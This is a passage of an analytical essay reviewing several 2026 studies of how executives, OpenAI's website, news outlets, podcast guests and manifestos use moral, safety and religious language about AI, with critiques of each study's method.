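Adherence rose for five of the seven, and the most extreme scores in both directions date from after the launch of ChatGPT. But two texts are little evidence of a change of mind. Altman's two texts appeared two months apart, one in The Washington Post and one on his own website. Amodei's 2023 text was a speech about his company's safety policy at a summit on AI safety, and his 2024 essay was about AI's benefits. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the occasion.

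Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledge a risk and then respond in a way that favours technology, for instance by proposing a technical fix or arguing that the benefits outweigh the harm. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledges no risks. Pérez-Urbina calls the combination of an admitted risk and a technical fix "particularly insidious", because repetition makes it seem like common sense. That may be so, but the 13 include Amodei's speech, the text most opposed to the doctrine, so finding this pattern in a text doesn't show whether its admission of risk is token or serious.

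The weights also build in a judgement, because admitting a risk earns 1 point against the doctrine while a technical remedy earns 2 points for it. An executive who wrote one sentence admitting that AI might escape control and another proposing research to prevent it would be scored as favouring technological supremacy. The rule makes sense for schools, where laptops are a poor substitute for teachers, but much less sense for a fault in a machine, which engineers presumably have to help repair. Pérez-Urbina reports no second coder, so nobody knows how closely another reader's scores would match.

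A text can score highly on Cult of Technology without using any religious words, as the sample sentence does. "We're summoning the demon" would probably count as admitting a risk and so lower the score. Pérez-Urbina leaves the doctrine's "quasi-religious nature" to later research.

### "Safety" and "ethics" at OpenAI

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025, and reviewed 180 of the company's research publications. They counted words by computer, grouping variants such as "safe" and "safely", and then read the passages that mentioned ethics. Some of the yearly totals for the website are below.

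| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles contain "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mention ethics in the text. The word is more common in the research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Two of the three publications that use it most had co-authors from outside the company.

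These are raw totals, so the tenfold rise in "safety" between 2022 and 2024 may be partly because OpenAI published more. But publishing more can't explain why "alignment" became rarer over the same two years. The company's public language seems to have moved from a researcher's word towards words that a regulator or a customer would recognise.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", which usually means using talk of ethics to protect a reputation. Their numbers don't support this charge well, because OpenAI hardly talked about ethics. They argue more convincingly that "safety" favours technical staff and compliance work over questions of justice. Timnit Gebru's complaint that companies exploit workers and take people's data, for example, is hard to restate as a safety problem. The totals also don't distinguish between the dangers OpenAI might have meant,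 since "safety" covers both a chatbot giving a teenager bad advice and a machine killing everyone.

### The morals of news stories

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) ask what lessons news stories about AI teach and whether those lessons vary by region. They gathered 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI, and the rest, from the same search, were mainly about something else. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to up to three keywords. Human readers checked a sample and rated 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

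North American stories about AI had morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias more often than stories from elsewhere, and morals about progress, prosperity or cooperation less often. Overall, they were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral.

Piper and Pearman attribute most of this gap to the generally negative tone of North American news. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when they compared stories of similar tone. North American articles about AI had a 33% chance of a negative rating, compared with 41% for North American articles on other topics. In the other regions, the chance was 13–15% for articles about AI and 15–25% for articles on other topics.

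The wording of their instructions weakens this explanation. They asked the models whether an article represented AI positively, negatively or neutrally, not how gloomy it was. If American journalists were unusually worried about AI, they would both portray it negatively and draw cautionary morals, so adjusting for the portrayal would remove much of the difference it was supposed to explain. The 15-point gap is good evidence about these 12 news organisations, but its cause is still unclear. One of the two Chinese sources, China Daily, belongs to the state, which has its own reasons to print hopeful stories about technology.

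Their list of cautionary keywords has no religious words. It includes both "justice" and "safety", so a story about racist software and a story about extinction can count as having the same kind of moral, although the people who tell them often disagree about what matters most.

### Slow down or speed up

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to group words without fixed categories, drawing on 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to 2024 and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. The software represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts, and then looked for clusters, which the researchers named. On Twitter, the words closest to the "Existential Risk" cluster were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", so people evidently used words for paradise and extinction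 in similar contexts. In the newspapers, "doomsday" appeared near "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop".

They also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They distinguish three debates in all this material: method (whether experts should write a system's rules or let it learn from data), mind (whether AI is a tool or something closer to a colleague) and morality (mostly whether to slow development or speed it up). Those who discussed morality tended to stress only the benefits or only the risks.

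The interviews are most useful on who is answerable. Most interviewees agreed that AI was already having large effects on society, but they tended to blame the data or leave the hard choices to other people and institutions. One man had sat on an international organisation's AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard. He was frustrated because, as he told it, the other members wanted to treat the AI itself as a moral agent but couldn't find a way to.

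Anthis and colleagues suspect that warnings about AI lose their call for regulation as they spread. An investor may hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as just "superintelligence is coming". They give a good example in Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, but the study did not measure whether warnings usually have this effect. Its sources are in English and largely American, one researcher coded all the interviews, and the last interview took place in 2023, long before the alarms of 2026.

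### Whether experts disagree about morals

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested whether people who argue about AI mostly want the same things, in which case better evidence could settle much of the argument. It analyzed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series in which scientists and executives often discuss AI. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third reconciled their versions. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises that clashed.

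The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs compared on extinction. The table shows what the underlying disagreements were about. The "expected" columns show what the shares would be if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Extinction: expected | Extinction: found | Jobs: expected | Jobs: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
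| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are typical. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether well-behaved systems could contain a rogue one.

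Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they made up about a third of the disagreements. But that debate was small, and the share was not statistically significantly higher than expected.

The method can find moral disagreement when two people state opposite values. When the founder of a chatbot company said that her product made users less lonely, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that he preferred real human contact, the models classified all their disagreements as disagreements about values. The models also inferred premises that speakers left unstated, and 42.5% of all value premises were inferred this way. Koçak and colleagues add that a separate project, in which opposing experts debated for months, reached the same diagnosis.

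But the choice of pairs leaves out an important kind of moral disagreement. The models compared only optimists with pessimists, who differ on extinction largely in what they expect to happen. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger would both count as pessimists, since both think AI may well kill everyone. They disagree about whether a decent person can go on working at a company that builds it, but they would never be compared under this design. The rules also exclude differences of emphasis, which would leave out much of the dispute over whether extinction or present injustice deserves attention first.

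Having models fill in unspoken values doesn't solve this problem. A model completing an argument about extinction will naturally supply the premise that extinction is bad, which nearly everyone accepts, but it is less likely to supply a premise about who may take risks with other people's lives. The human checks don't solve it either. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking the extraction, not whether the models had correctly classed a clash as causal or moral.

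For example, Andreessen had said on the podcast that claims about AI destroying humanity were unfalsifiable. The models recorded his view as a premise that such claims are "religious speculation rather than science" and classed it as a definition. That is reasonable as logic, since he was saying what counts as science. But people who call an opponent's view religious usually also mean that the opponent is gullible or fanatical, and this method leaves that accusation out.

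The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline result suggests. Podcast guests' disagreements about how dangerous AI is are mainly about what AI will do. People who agree about the danger may still be deeply divided over which responses to it are morally permissible.

### Three manifestos and the inevitable future

Close reading can reveal things that sorting premises misses. Oldenburg and Papyshev (*The Stories We Govern By*, 2025) compared three texts: "The Problem" by MIRI (Yudkowsky's institute), Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of DAIR (Gebru's institute). They asked the same four questions about each text: what future it advocates, who it presents as winning and losing, what role it gives science and technology, and how much it suggests people can still change.

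Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR each present the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. MIRI expects extinction unless governments agree on an international "off switch". Andreessen expects prosperity as long as nobody obstructs the market. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless the communities it affects help direct the research. Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three texts deterministic and prefer a pragmatic approach, in which regulators watch what systems do and adjust the rules.

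Saying that an outcome is "inevitable unless" people act is a weak kind of inevitability, though. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. Almost any manifesto would fit the pattern, because people write manifestos to say that things will go badly if nobody listens. Amodei's claim in January that nobody could stop the technology, or even slow it much, was closer to determinism, because it ruled out one of the remedies.

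The comparison is more useful for showing whom each writer trusts to act. MIRI looks to governments working together, Andreessen to entrepreneurs, and DAIR to people whom technology companies usually ignore. But three texts can't represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev give no counts. They also say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

### Counting religious words and testing their effects

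Counting religious language about AI takes more than a list of words, because the same word can have different meanings. Wilfley and colleagues found that "policy" was very common on OpenAI's website in 2017, with 143 uses, mainly because engineers use it for the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Religious words can mislead a count in the same way. Software companies employ "evangelists", journalists call Geoffrey Hinton a "godfather" of AI, and a database company is named Oracle. A salesman whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed said that some clients had tried to build a chatbot they called a "God bot".

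A coder would also have to decide whether each speaker was stating a belief, using a metaphor or making an accusation. A Baptist pastor who preached that "AI wants to be God" was stating a belief, but a columnist could use the same words to mock a chief executive. At least two people would need to code the same passages separately and report how often they agreed.

These six studies offer almost no evidence about how moral or religious language affects an audience, though many people in this debate have already assumed an answer. Amodei thinks that quasi-religious talk helped cause a backlash against concern about AI. Carissa Véliz worries that religious language helps leaders inspire obedience. Both could be right about different listeners. The closest evidence is from one interviewee, who said that when he heard "catastrophic" or other "big sounding words", "I switch off completely". He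 was one man, and "catastrophic" isn't a religious word. The headline experiments on whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms varied which danger people read about, not the kind of language that described it.

An experiment could test this. Researchers would write two versions of a warning with the same facts and the same proposed law. In one they would write that developers may lose control of their systems, and in the other that developers are summoning a demon. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, and then say how likely the danger seemed, whether they supported the law and how far they trusted the speaker. If about half the readers of the plain version supported the law, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Pastors and chief executives seldom address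 the same audience, so it would also be useful to know whether churchgoers and atheists react differently, but testing that would take several times as many people.
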